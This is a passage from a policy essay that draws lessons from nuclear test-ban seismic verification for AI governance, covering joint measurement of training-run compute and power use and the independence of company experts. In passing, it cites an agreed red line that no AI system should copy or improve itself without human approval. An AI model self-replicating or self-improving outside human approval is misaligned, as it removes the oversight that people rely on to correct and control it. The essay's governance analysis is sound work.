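The Soviet Union held no nuclear tests in 1986, so the stations' effect was at first mainly political. For decades Moscow had treated inspectors as spies, and now American scientists were working near its main test site. That August the US House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above 1 kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who worked on the measure, says in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that it surprised even supporters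 of a test ban.

Von Hippel and colleagues helped organise this work and naturally give it a good deal of credit, but the dates they report show that its influence was limited. Gorbachev had stopped testing before the agreement, and the Senate did not pass a moratorium until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

### Was there anything to negotiate without them?

The history partly supports the claim that governments would have had little to negotiate about without shared measurements. In 1958 the experts easily agreed about tests in the atmosphere and under water but quarrelled about underground tests. The 1963 treaty bans the first two kinds but not the third.

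But even without the measurements, fallout and the weapons laboratories' wish to keep testing would have led to much the same treaty. The measurements also can't explain why the treaty banned tests in space, or why Moscow accepted a text in 1963 that it had rejected a year earlier. Robert Martin, an American delegate, told ADST that even with every technical detail settled, "you still required a political decision" in both capitals at once.

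The experts probably did the most to narrow the choices. By the end of 1958, American officials knew they could have either a ban on atmospheric tests with simple monitoring or a complete ban that required more inspections and left more doubt. The scientists could not make them choose either one.

### What AI researchers can measure together

Several bodies in AI resemble these. Chinese and Western scientists have met in a private capacity at the International Dialogues on AI Safety since 2023, much as scientists do at Pugwash. In Beijing in 2024 they agreed on "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has more than 100 contributors and an advisory panel nominated by governments. It summarises evidence without recommending policies, so its contributors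 need not share the policy aim that Haas requires.

Some joint statements come from within the AI industry. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers from laboratories and universities published a paper about the automation of AI research. The company employees who signed the July letter agreed only that governments should have the option of slowing such automation, a much narrower aim than a test ban.

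Seismologists had an advantage over all these groups because the ground moves the same way no matter who measures it. The closest equivalent in AI is computation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that inspectors can quantify computation from chips' speed, memory and connections. The Board also finds that researchers cannot yet examine a model's inner workings well enough to show others that claims about it are true.

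Governments care about what a model can do, and FLOP are only an indirect sign of that, as seismic magnitude is of yield. Magnitude relates to yield in a way that depends on rock, which does not change from year to year, so each new explosion helped seismologists estimate the relationship better, but the relationship between FLOP and capability changes whenever developers find better methods. AI researchers could agree on the size of a training run and still disagree about whether the model was dangerous.

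American and Chinese researchers could more easily agree on how to detect a training run. They could measure a data centre's power use during a run of known size and publish the readings. Other researchers could then use the readings to calibrate detection by power meter, as the chemical explosions were used to calibrate detection by seismometer. The readings would also replace some of the simulated data now in use.

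Panda and McKeon propose an exchange among verification experts and argue that technical work should begin even when a political opening seems unlikely. The Group of Scientific Experts is a good precedent, since it worked for almost 20 years before governments were ready to use its results. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) has already brought together experts to discuss which nuclear lessons apply to AI, although much of the discussion was about the use of AI in nuclear command systems.

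In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, Amodo is more confident than Panda and McKeon that better tools will lead to agreement, and credits verification technology with "extraordinary international coordination" on nuclear weapons. The history of the test-ban talks fits Panda and McKeon's caution better. Seismologists had largely solved the verification problem of 1963 by the end of that decade, but governments didn't conclude a comprehensive treaty until 1996.

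### Experts who work for the companies

Many of the people who know most about large training runs work for the companies that a cap would restrict. They often own shares in those companies, and confidentiality rules may prevent them from publishing their evidence. Employees who call for slower progress may be giving up money, which makes them more believable, unless the proposed rule would hurt rival companies more than their own.

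The test-ban experts were not independent either. Carl Romney, who presented much of the American seismic data, worked for the Department of Defense. Harold Brown, who helped calculate that the network needed 650 posts, came from Livermore, which designed nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, the Defense Department increased government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold, according to Barth, so even university seismologists came to depend on money from one side of the debate.

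Outsiders could check some of what these scientists told them. After the Rainier test, the Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected it no more than 250 miles away. Scientists who knew the figure was wrong protested, and the commission raised it to about 2,300 miles because a station in Alaska had recorded the explosion. If an AI company understated the size of a training run today, researchers elsewhere would usually have no record of their own to compare with its figure. Hiring more independent experts would not solve this problem unless they had access to the companies' data.
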